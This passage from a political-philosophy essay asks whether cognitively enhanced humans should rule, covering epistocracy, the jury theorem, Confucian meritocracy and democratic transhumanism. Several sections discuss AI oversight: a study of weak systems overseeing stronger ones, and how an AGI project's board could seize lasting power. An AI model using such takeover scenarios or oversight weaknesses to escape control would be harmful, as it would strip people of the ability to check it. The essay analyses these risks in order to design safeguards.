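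Estlund also thinks democracy has to be reasonably good at making decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could settle every question by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally and costs much less than an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent should not release him after a proper trial, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. In the same way, people have a duty to obey many democratic laws that are mistaken. Democracy needs to do better than chance and better than any other system that all qualified people could accept, but it does not need to do better than the best council anyone could assemble.

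One reason a reasonable person might reject rule by proven experts is that the experts may have hidden biases. Estlund made this argument in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, whose research compared the views of more and less educated people while controlling for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund pointed out that researchers did not always know to control for those traits, and that there may be other traits that go with education and distort people's judgement more than education improves it. His objection requires only that a sensible person could suspect such a trait, and he does not claim that one exists.

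Enhancement would give people more reason for suspicion than a university degree does. The enhanced would disproportionately include people who could afford the treatment early or who trusted the companies selling it. The treatment might also change what people care about in ways nobody had thought to measure, and it could do so to every member of the elite at once. Bognar imagines some people refusing enhancement out of distrust, and they would be the least likely to accept such an elite. But Bognar describes their resistance as irrational. If irrational distrust is disqualified, their objection might not count under Estlund's rule, and the enhanced would have a strong interest in classifying it as irrational.

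According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among democratic theorists is that disagreement about who the experts are and the risk of hidden bias make epistocracy unjustifiable. Jay finds neither objection convincing. Voters who cannot recognise expertise will also struggle to elect a competent government, and democracies have biases of their own, such as favouring populist measures. He adds that knowing better sometimes does give a person authority over others, as when a bystander who knows first aid gives the orders after a road accident. He is right about the accident, but a government's authority doesn't end when an ambulance arrives, and the people it governs, unlike those at the scene, don't all want the same thing.

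*Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* describes a concern among scholars that epistocracy would give more influence to already advantaged groups and less to disadvantaged ones. Brennan considers two versions of this objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* and concludes that both fail.

Brennan replies to Estlund that he never claimed experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. This avoids the fallacy, but it still requires a way to identify the incompetent, and Brennan gives an example of how an exam could get this wrong. Sally knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her well-informed and sensible sister does. She may be a competent voter, but she would fail the exam. An unenhanced voter who relied on a trustworthy AI adviser would be in the same position.

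Estlund recognises that a very large difference in ability is harder for his side to deal with. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) considers a right against "asymmetrical subjection", which means that nobody should have legal power over others who lack the same power over them. Majority rule still subjects people to one another's wills, but symmetrically. Yet almost everyone accepts that adults may deny the vote to children, who fall below some threshold of competence and would choose much worse. Estlund thinks democrats must explain why that threshold should be no higher than it is now, but he does not explain it in the paper.

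The enhanced could compare unenhanced adults to children, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. Estlund doubts that a person may override a quite competent adult's private choices merely by being more competent still. By the same reasoning, a large gap in ability would not justify excluding the unenhanced from voting unless they also fell below the threshold of competence. *Competence and Equality* (Mráz 2016) defends a similar rule for voting, that differences in competence above a minimal level do not justify unequal votes. Children's exclusion is also temporary, and every adult voter has been through it, whereas unenhanced adults might have to choose between altering their brains and never voting again. However, if the threshold depends on how hard the decisions are, people can fall below it without changing at all, as in Brennan's example of the struggling jurors.

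### What the jury theorem shows

So far the argument has taken for granted that the enhanced would decide better as a body. That does not follow from their being better individually, because a council is small, an electorate is large, and numbers can make up for a great deal. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to get the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

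P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), adding up every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. The table applies the formula to a council of nine and an electorate of 1,001.

| Group | Chance each member is right | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 independent judges | 80% | 98% |
| 9 judges whose shared errors make them equivalent to 3 | 80% | 90% |
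| 1,001 independent voters | 55% | 99.9% |
| 1,001 voters whose shared errors make them equivalent to 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 independent voters, each slightly worse than chance | 45% | less than 0.1% |

Nine excellent judges are therefore less likely to reach the right decision than 1,001 mediocre voters, provided that the voters are independent. About 420 such voters would match the judges. If the voters share errors, the electorate is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the council of judges.

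Errors are nearly always shared to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make them independent, because they have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts. If that evidence is misleading, most of them will make the same mistake. In a more realistic version of the theorem, adding voters therefore improves accuracy only up to a limit. If the shared circumstances mislead voters on one question in five and help them on the rest, even an unlimited electorate will be right only about 80 per cent of the time. Nine council members with the same implant, training and AI adviser might likewise be no more independent than three, which would reduce their accuracy to 90 per cent.

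Dietrich (2008) shows that the two assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, competence and independence, are never justified together. To treat votes as independent, we have to hold fixed whatever the voters share, such as a false news report. But once we hold the false report fixed, we have no reason to expect each voter to be right more often than wrong.

Estlund does not base his defence of democracy on the theorem either, because many political choices involve more than two options and voters can easily do worse than chance. In a racist society, most people may be wrong about every question that involves race, and a large majority is then almost certain to be wrong, as the last row of the table shows. He also thinks voters have to be clearly better than chance, and this condition is more demanding than his own example suggests. He says that 1,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent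 of the time are almost certain to reach the right answer, but the formula gives a probability of about 73 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent would take around 10,000 such voters.

The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent, which enhancement would change. Adding two voters who are right 55 per cent of the time to the nine judges lowers the majority's accuracy from 98.0 to 97.2 per cent. This is a reason against counting every vote equally, but not a reason to exclude the unenhanced. If everyone's competence were known and their errors were independent, the most accurate rule would weight each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A judge at 80 per cent would then count for about seven voters at 55 per cent, and nobody more accurate than a coin toss would have a weight of zero, because each would add information. On purely statistical grounds, Mill's plural voting is therefore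 better than rule by Plato's guardians.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities. According to the encyclopedia entry, an easily measured substitute, such as a university education, may exclude people who are just as competent. Raising every voter's accuracy would also improve decisions, without ranking anybody. If each voter's accuracy rose from 55 to 60 per cent, the majority in an electorate equivalent to 101 independent voters would be right about 98 per cent of the time, as often as the nine judges. That supports the philosopher John Danaher's proposal to enhance citizens generally at least as well as it supports rule by an enhanced elite.

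### Skill at means and authority over ends

All these calculations apply only if there is a correct answer for voters to find. That is most plausible when the question is about means, as in Jay's examples of whether higher interest rates will affect inflation and whether a particular measure will reduce crime. People can eventually see who was right, so the enhanced could build up a public record. If they had predicted the effects of taxes far better than anyone else for 20 years, a reasonable person could hardly doubt their skill at it. Much of the disagreement about who the experts are might then disappear, at least for such questions.

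Expertise alone cannot settle questions about ends. Brennan describes an election between one candidate who would damage civil liberties but help the economy grow and another who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A brilliant economist can estimate how deep the recession would be, but the estimate does not determine how much growth a country should give up for its freedoms. A voter who knew no economics might still have a reasonable view on that question.

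Enhancement could probably also improve people's judgement about ends to some extent. People often support a goal because they have made a factual mistake, overlooked a contradiction or failed to imagine someone else's life, and better thinking would help with all three. Sparrow observes that on some theories moral enhancement would have to be cognitive, because acting morally means responding to the right principles. He also accepts that nearly everyone condemns murder, rape and torture, so a treatment that made people less likely to commit them would be an improvement on almost any view.

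Beyond such cases, people disagree about the standard. Some cultures admire self-reliance and others compassion. More altruism towards strangers may make someone a worse parent. Sparrow gives the example of a judge whose heightened empathy leads them to acquit a plainly guilty defendant. Ram-Tiktin replies that a truly morally enhanced judge would weigh empathy against the other duties of the office. That may well be so, but someone would still have to distinguish the truly enhanced from the merely empathetic, and moral judgements do not produce a record of successful predictions. The examiners would have to compare the candidates' moral views with their own, so they would be likely to fail anyone whose moral understanding exceeded their own, as well as anyone who was simply wrong.

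The nature of moral truth also matters. Brennan assumes that his case for epistocracy works on any theory of moral truth, an assumption that van der Haak examines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the jury theorem does not require moral facts independent of human beings, because a society could create its own standards, as long as they were in place before the vote. The enhanced might be better at applying such standards, but they would have no special claim to set them, because the standards would come from the whole society, including its unenhanced members. If moral truths do hold independently, the enhanced might discover some that nobody else could recognise. They would then be like Estlund's Catholics, who may be right and still have no authority over people who reasonably disagree.

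One compromise is to let the whole electorate choose the ends and the enhanced choose the means, but most choices of means also affect the ends. A forecast that a policy will raise average income by 3 per cent may be accurate and still omit that unenhanced workers will earn less, if the forecasters did not think their wages worth reporting separately.

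## How would a council of enhanced humans work, and who could check it?

Neither Helm-Burger nor Yudkowsky designs a council of enhanced humans, so a design has to draw on other sources. Confucian political philosophers have produced the most detailed modern designs for rule by the able, drawing on the examinations that imperial China used to select its officials. The rulers in these designs are unenhanced humans who have studied hard and proved themselves in lesser posts, and other unenhanced humans can still understand what they do.

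### Three Confucian models

Jiang Qing, who founded a private academy in Guizhou, has the most elaborate plan. Bell's *Introduction* to a book of Jiang's proposals describes a parliament with three chambers. Voters elect the House of the People. Scholars nominate candidates for the House of Ru (a *ru* is a Confucian scholar), and the candidates then take an examination on the classics and serve a trial period in lower levels of government. A direct descendant of Confucius picks the House of the Nation from descendants of sages and rulers, retired officials, history professors and representatives of the main religions. A bill needs the support of two chambers, and the House of Ru can veto it. Jiang also wants an Academy of scholars to set the examinations, train members of the House of Ru, settle serious conflicts between state bodies and recall top leaders who neglect their duties.

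Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a simpler design in which local government would be fully democratic. Nationally, an elected lower house would share power with an upper house whose members qualify by examination or experience. The rule of law and human rights would bind both houses. According to Tan's (2021) review of Bai's book *Against Political Equality*, this division of power rests on Bai's belief that ordinary people can tell whether a government satisfies them, but not which policies would do so.

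Daniel Bell, a political theorist who has taught for many years in China, once favoured a similar arrangement. Reset DOC's *But then Beijing will be like Luxembourg?* describes his plan for an upper house, selected by competitive examination, that would restrain an elected lower house. He later concluded that the lower house would overshadow the upper house, because voting gives people a sense of power that they won't give up. Bai's review of Bell's book *The China Model* describes the system Bell came to favour instead, with elections at the bottom, experiments in the middle, and leaders at the top who have risen through examinations and years of assessed work. Bell thinks this requires one-party rule, since few people would train for decades without some guarantee that the posts would still exist. A referendum every 50 years or so would show that the public accepted the system.

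In *Assessing China's Political System*, Bell (2017) stresses that he is defending an ideal for China and would not recommend it to Italy or Canada, where people are attached to democracy. But one of his reasons applies more widely. The framers of the American constitution could expect society to change slowly, so they concentrated on getting the institutions right. With AI and other rapid changes ahead, he argues, the quality of leaders will matter even more than the quality of institutions.

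### From advice to sovereignty

A council of enhanced humans could have one or more of four powers. The Confucian designs include a model for each power except the mildest.

| Power | What the council could do | Closest Confucian model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publish forecasts and recommendations that parliament must answer but may reject | None |
| Veto | Block bills, but not pass them alone | Jiang's House of Ru |
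| Guardianship | Recall leaders and settle disputes under the constitution | Jiang's Academy |
| Government | Make policy and direct the officials who carry it out | The top level of Bell's China model |

In the weak version of the design, the chamber only advises. If its members prove foolish or corrupt, or the treatment never worked, parliament can stop listening, and the country has lost little more than their salaries. But the chamber might gain power over time. If it forecast the effects of laws correctly for 20 years, a minister who rejected its advice and then failed would have no excuse. Few ministers would therefore reject it, and parliament would hardly ever use its legal power to do so. Making ministers publish their own forecasts before they saw the chamber's could slow this down, and would at least keep them in practice.

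A council that can only block bills cannot pass an oppressive one. Jiang says of his own design that if the House of Ru proposed to restrict religious freedom, the other two chambers would stop it. But a veto can also preserve existing restrictions. An enhanced council could block a bill to tax the enhanced, open the clinics to everybody or shorten councillors' terms. A constitution that gave the council a veto would have to exempt bills about the council itself and about access to enhancement.

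The strong version is a sovereign council, which makes the final decisions and answers to nobody between referendums, if it holds any. Its supporters could borrow Bell's argument that bad decisions by a great power's leaders can be disastrous for the whole world, and that elected leaders may be novices, spend much of their time raising money and think only as far as the next election. Patten, in *Democracy or Hierarchy?*, his critique of Bai, objects to such comparisons because they judge real democracies against an ideal meritocracy. He would also compare the two systems when they fail, and he thinks a corrupt democracy is at least tolerable while a corrupt hierarchy is much worse. Enhancement strengthens his point, since bad rulers who can outthink everyone else would be unusually hard to remove.

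People might never accept a sovereign council. Tang (2022), in *Is Confucian Political Meritocracy a Viable Alternative to Democracy?*, argues that democracy rests on a working assumption that people are equal, which needs no proof. Once a society has absorbed that assumption, nobody can openly justify power by natural superiority. Tang thinks this is true even in China, where arguing for political inequality would be political suicide for the Communist Party. Enhancement would strain the assumption more than anything has so far, because it would make one kind of inequality obvious. Not everyone insists on democratic rule even now. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought well of government by the military or a strong leader.

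Even if people consent to a council at first, their consent might not last. Patten doubts that an unelected government can coexist for long with free speech and free assembly, because people will use those freedoms to demand the vote, and the rulers will then have to grant it or take the freedoms away. He was writing about Bai's upper house, which shares power with an elected one, so a council that ruled alone would presumably face that choice sooner.

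### Who sits, and who certifies them

Reserving council seats for enhanced people would be a crude rule, because if enhancement improved ability only slightly, many unenhanced people would be more capable than the councillors. Filling the seats by an examination open to everyone would avoid this problem, and if enhancement improved ability greatly, enhanced people would still win nearly all the seats.

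An examination measures only part of what a councillor needs. Bell would use examinations mainly to test intellectual ability, and he thinks evaluation by colleagues may be the best available measure of virtue. Jiang's trial period is probably the most useful element for an enhanced council. If a candidate spent several years running a city's hospitals, unenhanced colleagues and patients could judge the work. They would learn something about the candidate's honesty and patience before the candidate moved on to work they could not follow. The evidence would be imperfect, because someone may behave well only while others can check.

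Marking the examination becomes harder as the candidates become more able. An examiner can check a mathematical proof that they could never have found, but there is no comparable test for an essay on whether to go to war. If only enhanced people were competent to mark such essays, the council would in effect choose its own successors. Patten expects that whoever selects an elite will gain tremendous power, and that loyalty to the selector's goals will become what matters. Jiang's Academy concentrates that power more than most arrangements would, because the same scholars train the candidates, set the examination and can recall leaders afterwards. Bell doubts that Jiang's critics would rely on the scholars' virtue to restrain them. To "guard the guardians", he suggests term limits and stiff penalties for corruption.

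Even a demanding examination can certify the wrong people. The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* points out, and Bell acknowledges, that personal connections, corruption and factional fighting also help decide who rises in Chinese politics. Enhancement would add the danger Sparrow warned about, a bogus science of virtue. Some recent Confucian theorists propose letting randomly chosen citizens decide which officials to promote. An enhanced council could combine this with an examination. Enhanced examiners would decide who was competent, and a jury of citizens would choose among the people who passed. This would keep the examiners from making the final choice, although they could still exclude critics.

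Control over further enhancement may matter more than control over council seats. A council that decides who gets the next treatment also decides who will ever be able to pass the examination or criticise the council as an equal. Helm-Burger's *A path to human autonomy* names no authority to enforce its limits on self-modification or to decide who is too selfish or violent to be enhanced. A council with that power could judge its opponents too selfish. A separate licensing body with a majority of unenhanced members would be safer, but it would still depend on enhanced scientists for advice about new treatments, so it would need advisers whom the council did not appoint.

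### The intelligence ladder

Even if the councillors are honest and the examiners chose well, unenhanced citizens may be unable to judge whether a decision is good, because they cannot follow the reasons for it. This is the central difficulty of the design. A voter today who doubts the government's economic policy can find an opposition economist to explain what is wrong with it, and can more or less follow the explanation. If the gap in ability between councillors and citizens were large enough, voters could not understand any complete and accurate explanation of a decision.

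Helm-Burger's intelligence ladder is meant to bridge that gap. Each level of mind understands the levels immediately above and below it, so that the most enhanced keep a connection to "our unenhanced human roots". He gives the idea a single sentence and does not turn it into an institution. In a council design, the councillors might explain a decision to people slightly less enhanced than themselves, who question them until they are satisfied. Those people would then explain it to the next level down, and so on until the explanation reaches an unenhanced parliament. Governments already do something similar when a physicist briefs an engineer, who briefs a civil servant, who briefs a minister.

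Errors build up along the way. Imagine five links, each of which passes on a faithful account 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody further down corrects them, the chance that parliament hears a faithful account is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent.

With ten links it falls to 60 per cent. For five links to reach 95 per cent, each would have to be faithful about 99 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well people at different levels of enhancement would explain things to each other.

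Removing levels would reduce the number of retellings but widen the gap in ability at each one. The nearest measurements come from AI, where *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied chains of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones. Across four games, oversight succeeded between 9 and 52 per cent of the time when the gap was 400 Elo points, and less often when the overseen system was stronger still. In chess, a 400-point lead is enough for the stronger player to score about 91 per cent.

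People in the middle of the ladder might also have reasons to slant their reports. Many would hope to move up, and if the council decided who did, criticizing it would hurt their chances. They would serve the public better if the level below them appointed and paid them. The ladder also needs people at every level. If the moderately enhanced move up with each new treatment, they leave a gap between the council and the people below. A state might have to pay some people to stay moderately enhanced for their whole careers.

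A second ladder of different people would make errors easier to notice. If the two failed independently, both would deliver a false account only about 5 per cent of the time. In another 35 per cent of cases, exactly one would, and parliament would hear two conflicting accounts without knowing which to believe. It could at least postpone the decision if there were time to wait.

### Checks that need less understanding

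Rival councils would extend this arrangement to the highest level. Two councils could examine the same proposal separately, and the unenhanced parliament would decide when they disagreed. As with Condorcet's jury theorem, the benefit depends on independence, so the councils would need different enhancement methods and suppliers, different training, and different AI advisers.

Rivalry is less useful against interests that all the enhanced share. Two enhanced councils might disagree about energy policy but readily agree that councillors deserve the best treatments. Bai hopes that giving his upper house many members will prevent it from acting as a single interest group. Tan doubts that this would work, and cites a century of research on elites, from Vilfredo Pareto to C. Wright Mills, as grounds for suspecting that the members would still serve themselves.

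The council could also be required to publish its reasons. Joseph Chan, one of Jiang's critics, wants people to defend their political views with reasons that others can share, and a council could have the same duty. Jiang would have a records office write down what the highest leaders say and do, so that later generations can hold them to account. He would also revive the custom of giving dead rulers a title that reflects a judgment of their conduct. A posthumous title would do little to restrain an emulated councillor who did not expect to die. A more serious problem with published reasons is that a very clever council could probably find a persuasive argument for almost anything, and the public could not tell from reading it whether it was the council's real reason.

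Predictions are harder to fake. Before acting, the council could predict how unenhanced people's wages or life expectancy would change, and by what date. A statistics office outside its control would then measure the result. This fits Bai's view that people can judge whether a policy has satisfied them even if they could not have designed it. Patten likewise observes that voters with modest abilities can improve a government by being able to feel satisfied or dissatisfied. But as Tan says of Bai's lower house, feedback that rulers may ignore gives the people little power. A failed prediction should therefore have an automatic consequence, such as a vote on whether to remove the councillors who were responsible for it.

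The unenhanced would also have to choose what the office measured. Patten criticises Bai for treating economic growth as evidence of good government, because deciding how much to value growth is part of a government's job. The results of some decisions come too late to be a useful test. If the council wrongly approves a powerful AI system as safe, there may be nobody left to record the failure. Outcome tests therefore work best for routine policy and worst for the supervision of AI, which was the strongest reason for having an enhanced council.

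Independent AI auditors could examine such decisions beforehand. An auditor would have to be capable enough to follow the council's reasoning, and the public would need reasons to trust it. *Rapid fire governance* proposes a "trust relay", in which people audit the first systems while humans still build AI, and each trusted system then helps to audit the next. To check a council this way, developers would have to build the first auditor before the council had any power over them. However, the relay is another chain, so an early mistake could pass to every later auditor. A good enough auditor might also make the council unnecessary, although checking a plan may be easier than devising one.

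A public power to dismiss the council is the check that requires the least understanding. Citizens who cannot say what the council did wrong may still know that life has become worse or that the councillors have become rich. Bell opposes electing top leaders, but he accepts that corruption is "a deadly threat" to China's political system because it lacks elections as a safety valve. Voters in a democracy feel that they can throw out corrupt leaders, whereas corruption in a meritocracy discredits the system itself. He adds that democracies such as India and Indonesia are even more corrupt than China, so elections may protect the system without making officials more honest.

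A referendum every 50 years would be too rare to keep the council in check. Someone who was 17 at one referendum would be 67 at the next. If emulated councillors thought ten times as fast as other people, they would have the equivalent of 500 years in office between votes. Fixed terms of a few years, with a right for citizens to force an earlier vote, would be a stronger check. But because some good policies hurt before they help, frequent votes would sometimes remove councillors who were right.

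### Values that change in office

An examination tests councillors only as they are when they take it, and later enhancements may change them. Helm-Burger describes a human being as a series of agents, each slightly different from the last. Biology limits how far a person can change, partly because people keep most of their neurons for life. An emulated person would have no such limit, and gene editing, implants and stem-cell grafts could loosen it for people with biological brains. A councillor might approve ten upgrades in turn, each small and apparently sensible, and end up with values that the examiners would have rejected.

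Competition for influence could shape how councillors change themselves. A councillor who edited out the need for rest, or the distress of overruling people who could not keep up, might win more arguments than one who did not. Colleagues would then have to make similar edits or lose influence. The council could end up caring less about the unenhanced even if no councillor meant them harm.

Bentham's Bulldog, writing for Forethought, answers a similar worry about AI by saying that human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway, which is probably true. But when a society's values change over several generations, its rulers' values change along with everyone else's, and each generation has some influence on the next. An enhanced council's values could shift within a single term while everyone else's stayed the same.

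The obvious remedy is to forbid councillors to modify themselves while in office, and to make anyone who has had an upgrade qualify again. But if AI kept improving, such a council would gradually lose the ability to understand it. Short terms would help, because newcomers with better enhancements could replace the old members after passing a new test. If a councillor were an emulation, a copy saved on the day of appointment could review the later version's decisions and say whether it agreed with them. The copy would be a person too, and would presumably have to consent to being woken.

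### How a founding group could become permanent

A society might never get the chance to choose between these designs, because the council could grow out of whichever project first built AGI. Forethought explains how such a project could become a world government without anyone planning it. If alignment is achievable, someone at the project has to decide what instructions the AI will follow, and the governing board will probably make the final decision. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the board will control the only superintelligence. The board might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Others would then regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

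This would take a large and concentrated burst of progress, and Forethought does not claim to know that one will happen. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government could step in and take control. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to gain access. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and describes its recommendations as weakly held.

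Enhancement could turn such a board into a permanent council without a conspiracy, though nobody has proposed this as a design. The board would need people who can supervise its AI, so it might have some of its own staff enhanced first. They would then be the only humans able to judge whether another team could safely take over. When their term ran out, they might report, perhaps sincerely, that a handover would be too dangerous, and no one outside could check. They would also decide who is enhanced next, and would naturally prefer people they trust.

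Forethought would have several democratic governments run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The note compares arrangements by how many people they represent. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens gains eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and extending representation to the whole world adds fewer than two more. By this measure, a council of 100 that represented only its own members would be two orders of magnitude better than a dictator and six worse than the coalition. The number of people represented is a crude measure of the diversity of their values, and councillors could try to represent others. But if all the councillors had the same enhancement, even counting them as 100 might overstate that diversity.

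Forethought also recommends giving each member country a fixed share of the votes. Under one person, one vote, a country could take over the project after AGI by rapidly multiplying its population with digital citizens. The same precaution would apply to a council that counted emulated members individually, since any of them might make a thousand copies of themselves. Forethought admits that fixed shares can become very unfair as populations change.

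The recommendation most relevant to preventing permanent rule is to make the first arrangement explicitly temporary. In its list of projects for a better post-AGI world, Forethought suggests that any major new institution should need reauthorisation after a set period. The model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent settlement started five years later and took another four, and the promise of renegotiation helped to persuade other countries to join. An enhanced council's powers should end automatically unless an unenhanced electorate or parliament renews them. Otherwise the council could stay in office by failing to agree on a successor.

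Intelsat's partners were sovereign states that could refuse a bad settlement, but people under an enhanced council might have no leverage to do so. Forethought gives three reasons why superintelligence tends to concentrate power: human labour soon becomes worthless, whoever can pay for the most computing power has the best thinking available, and an entire army can be built to obey one person. Earlier rulers who stayed past the end of their term had to worry that soldiers and officials would stop obeying them. The Intelligence Curse similarly objects to plans to put AGI under a central authority for safety, because that authority would itself gain unilateral power.

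A sunset clause or a power of dismissal works only if it can be enforced. Forethought suggests restricting the uses of AI that could assist a coup and buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could hand control of the army to the coup's leaders. For a council, this would mean putting the police, the armed forces and the computers that run any emulated councillors under commanders whom the council could neither appoint nor dismiss. These arrangements would have to be in place before the first councillor was enhanced, so that the people giving up control of these forces and computers would not yet be more intelligent than the people asking them to do so.

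## How could enhanced and unenhanced people share one democracy?

A council of enhanced people might become impossible to remove once its members could outthink everyone else. The democratic design avoids that risk by keeping everyone in a single electorate with equal votes. Defenders of this design can accept that people differ in ability. Estlund, for instance, grants that some citizens know better but denies that this gives them authority over the rest. An equal vote also has a practical use that depends little on ability, since people can vote out a government that has made their lives worse even if they don't know where its reasoning went wrong.

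Science journalist Ronald Bailey argues in Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy* that political equality never rested on biological facts. Human biology has not changed in the past two centuries, yet slavery and aristocracy gave way in many countries because political ideals changed. Liberal societies already apply the law equally to brilliant and stupid people, and he sees no reason why they should not apply it equally to enhanced and unenhanced people. This history shows that a society can choose equality despite differences in ability. It is weaker evidence that people would keep choosing equality if enhancement widened those differences, which have so far been small.

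### What a majority may decide

The bioethicist James Hughes is the best-known advocate of democratic transhumanism. Transhumanists want people to be free to use technology to live longer, think better and choose their moods. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes wants democratic decisions to guide the use of this technology. According to Bailey, Hughes sees social democracy as the best guarantee of the freedom to use it.

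Bailey replies that Hughes trusts majorities too much. When Bailey was writing, in about 2009, the social democracies Hughes praised, such as Germany and Sweden, banned many of the technologies Hughes wanted people to have. American majorities had a worse record. Elected legislatures passed laws under which doctors had forcibly sterilised some 66,000 people by the 1960s, and 38 states had outlawed marriage between black and white people by the 1920s. Bailey credits constitutional rights, enforced by the Supreme Court, with ending many such laws. He wants similar limits on votes about enhancement. Regulators could check whether a treatment is safe and effective, but neither they nor voters could forbid it as immoral.

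The same limits would protect people who refuse enhancement. Bailey relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a liberal state should not suppress a reasonable view of life merely because other citizens reject it. Wanting enhancement and wanting to remain unenhanced could both qualify as reasonable. Bailey also notes that if enhancement made people much more productive, a majority might instead be tempted to impose it on everyone. His model for refusal is the Amish, who decide among themselves which technologies to accept while living in a society that uses the ones they reject.

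Bailey's examples show how much constitutional limits depend on judges. The US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927. Bailey counts the Court's 1973 ruling on abortion among the protections, but the Court overturned it in 2022. If enhancement were powerful, the best lawyers would probably be enhanced, and a court of nine such lawyers that could overrule parliament would in effect be a small council of enhanced people. Unenhanced citizens would need some say over who sat on it. Rights against interference also don't help people who want enhancement but cannot afford it. Hughes has the stronger case here, because those people can vote for a government that will pay for it.

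### Losing the vote in practice

People can lose the vote in practice while still holding the legal right to it. Blodgett-Ford points out that the Supreme Court accepted the South's literacy tests and poll taxes, although the Constitution forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. The Nineteenth Amendment of 1920 stopped states from denying the vote because of sex but gave no one a positive right to vote, so Southern officials could use the same methods against women of colour. A constitution that merely forbade states to deny the vote because of enhancement would have the same weakness.

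Unenhanced people might be excluded without any hostility toward them. If most people voted through a neural implant, a government could close polling stations that few people still used. Ballots might become longer and more complicated because enhanced voters could look up the background instantly, and officials might drop the printed summary to save money. Enhanced people might develop a language that others could not learn, and the state might adopt it. Unenhanced citizens would still have a vote but might not know what they were voting on.

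A state can also restrict who becomes a citizen instead of which citizens may vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned literacy tests for American voters, but immigrants must still pass a civics test to become citizens. A country that guaranteed every citizen a vote could make citizenship depend on a cognitive test.

Blodgett-Ford proposes a Declaration of Rights and Responsibilities of Beings to protect both the unenhanced and people with extreme enhancements. The draft adapts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, changing the basis of government from the will of the people to the will of "all beings" and adding a responsibility towards all beings, whether or not they can vote. It defines a being as anything alive or conscious, including every kind of human, conscious AI, animals and plants. Blodgett-Ford chose this broad definition because a test of reason or dignity lets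 whoever writes it exclude people they look down on.

Under the draft, representatives would vote for beings who cannot vote themselves. American family courts offer two models: a guardian who argues for what is best for a child, and a lawyer who argues for what the child wants. Blodgett-Ford prefers the lawyer's role. The choice matters for unenhanced adults because an enhanced guardian who voted in their best interests could vote against everything they asked for. The draft's main weakness is its breadth. Someone would have to decide what a forest wants, and every vote cast for a forest would make an unenhanced person's vote count for less. Blodgett-Ford accepts that extending the vote so widely could in practice harm people who already have little power.

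Blodgett-Ford claims that a system is illegitimate if it shut people out of its design. The claim applies even if the system later gives them the vote, and even if their participation would have changed nothing. Canada, for example, gave some Indigenous men the vote in 1886 to assimilate them. Some leaders objected, and Indigenous councils had other arrangements in mind, such as membership of both their own nation and the Canadian state. Canada took the vote away in 1898.

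Taken strictly, the claim rules out nearly every existing constitution. It is also circular, since a convention to design the system needs rules about who may attend, and somebody has to write those rules first. Kinds of enhanced people that do not exist yet cannot attend. Blodgett-Ford therefore treats every constitution as provisional and wants periodic opportunities to redesign and ratify it. The unenhanced would have a place at the founding, probably while they were still the majority, but each later convention would give a more capable group another chance to persuade them to give up what they had won.

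### Enhancing the electorate

Political equality would be easier to maintain if the gap in ability never became very large. Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, recommends treatments that improve people's capacity to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. His argument starts from legitimacy, because governments coerce people and anyone who values freedom will want that justified. Democratic procedures could justify it by tending to produce good decisions, or by respecting citizens enough to give them a say and reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks enhancement would help with both, since citizens could absorb more evidence, resist emotional appeals and follow more of the government's reasoning. He borrows the example of a government that bans private schools based on long expert reports. It owes an explanation to parents who lose their choice of school,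 but few of them could follow the reports.

Danaher also argues that enhancement may be necessary. If public decisions become too complicated for citizens to follow, people will either resist them or defer to an elite. Deference is already a danger in courts. Jurors who cannot assess forensic evidence also cannot tell whether the expert is biased, so they tend to believe the expert. Enhancing only the judges might make matters worse, because everyone else in the courtroom would then depend on them. Danaher therefore wants enhancement to be widespread.

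Millions of people with the same implant might share more errors than they did before, which would make them less independent in Condorcet's sense. This casts doubt on his claim that enhanced voters would judge more independently because they would rely less on other people's opinions.

Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues make a parallel argument in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (2014) about the qualities people need to be good citizens. Some of these qualities are cognitive, such as political knowledge, and others involve feeling and motive, such as tolerance and a willingness to debate with opponents. Most of the evidence comes from education. Better-informed citizens tend to be more tolerant and more likely to vote, and some studies suggest that education causes part of the difference. A treatment that helped people learn might have similar effects if they also received a good education.

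This is an analogy with schooling, and nobody has measured such an effect from any enhancement. Jefferson and colleagues admit that people can use greater intelligence to defend their prejudices. Moral enhancement could even deepen a division between the enhanced and the unenhanced. Several studies found that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting in economic games, but a later study found that it increased trust only towards members of their own group. Enhanced people who took a drug like that might trust one another more without trusting the unenhanced any more.

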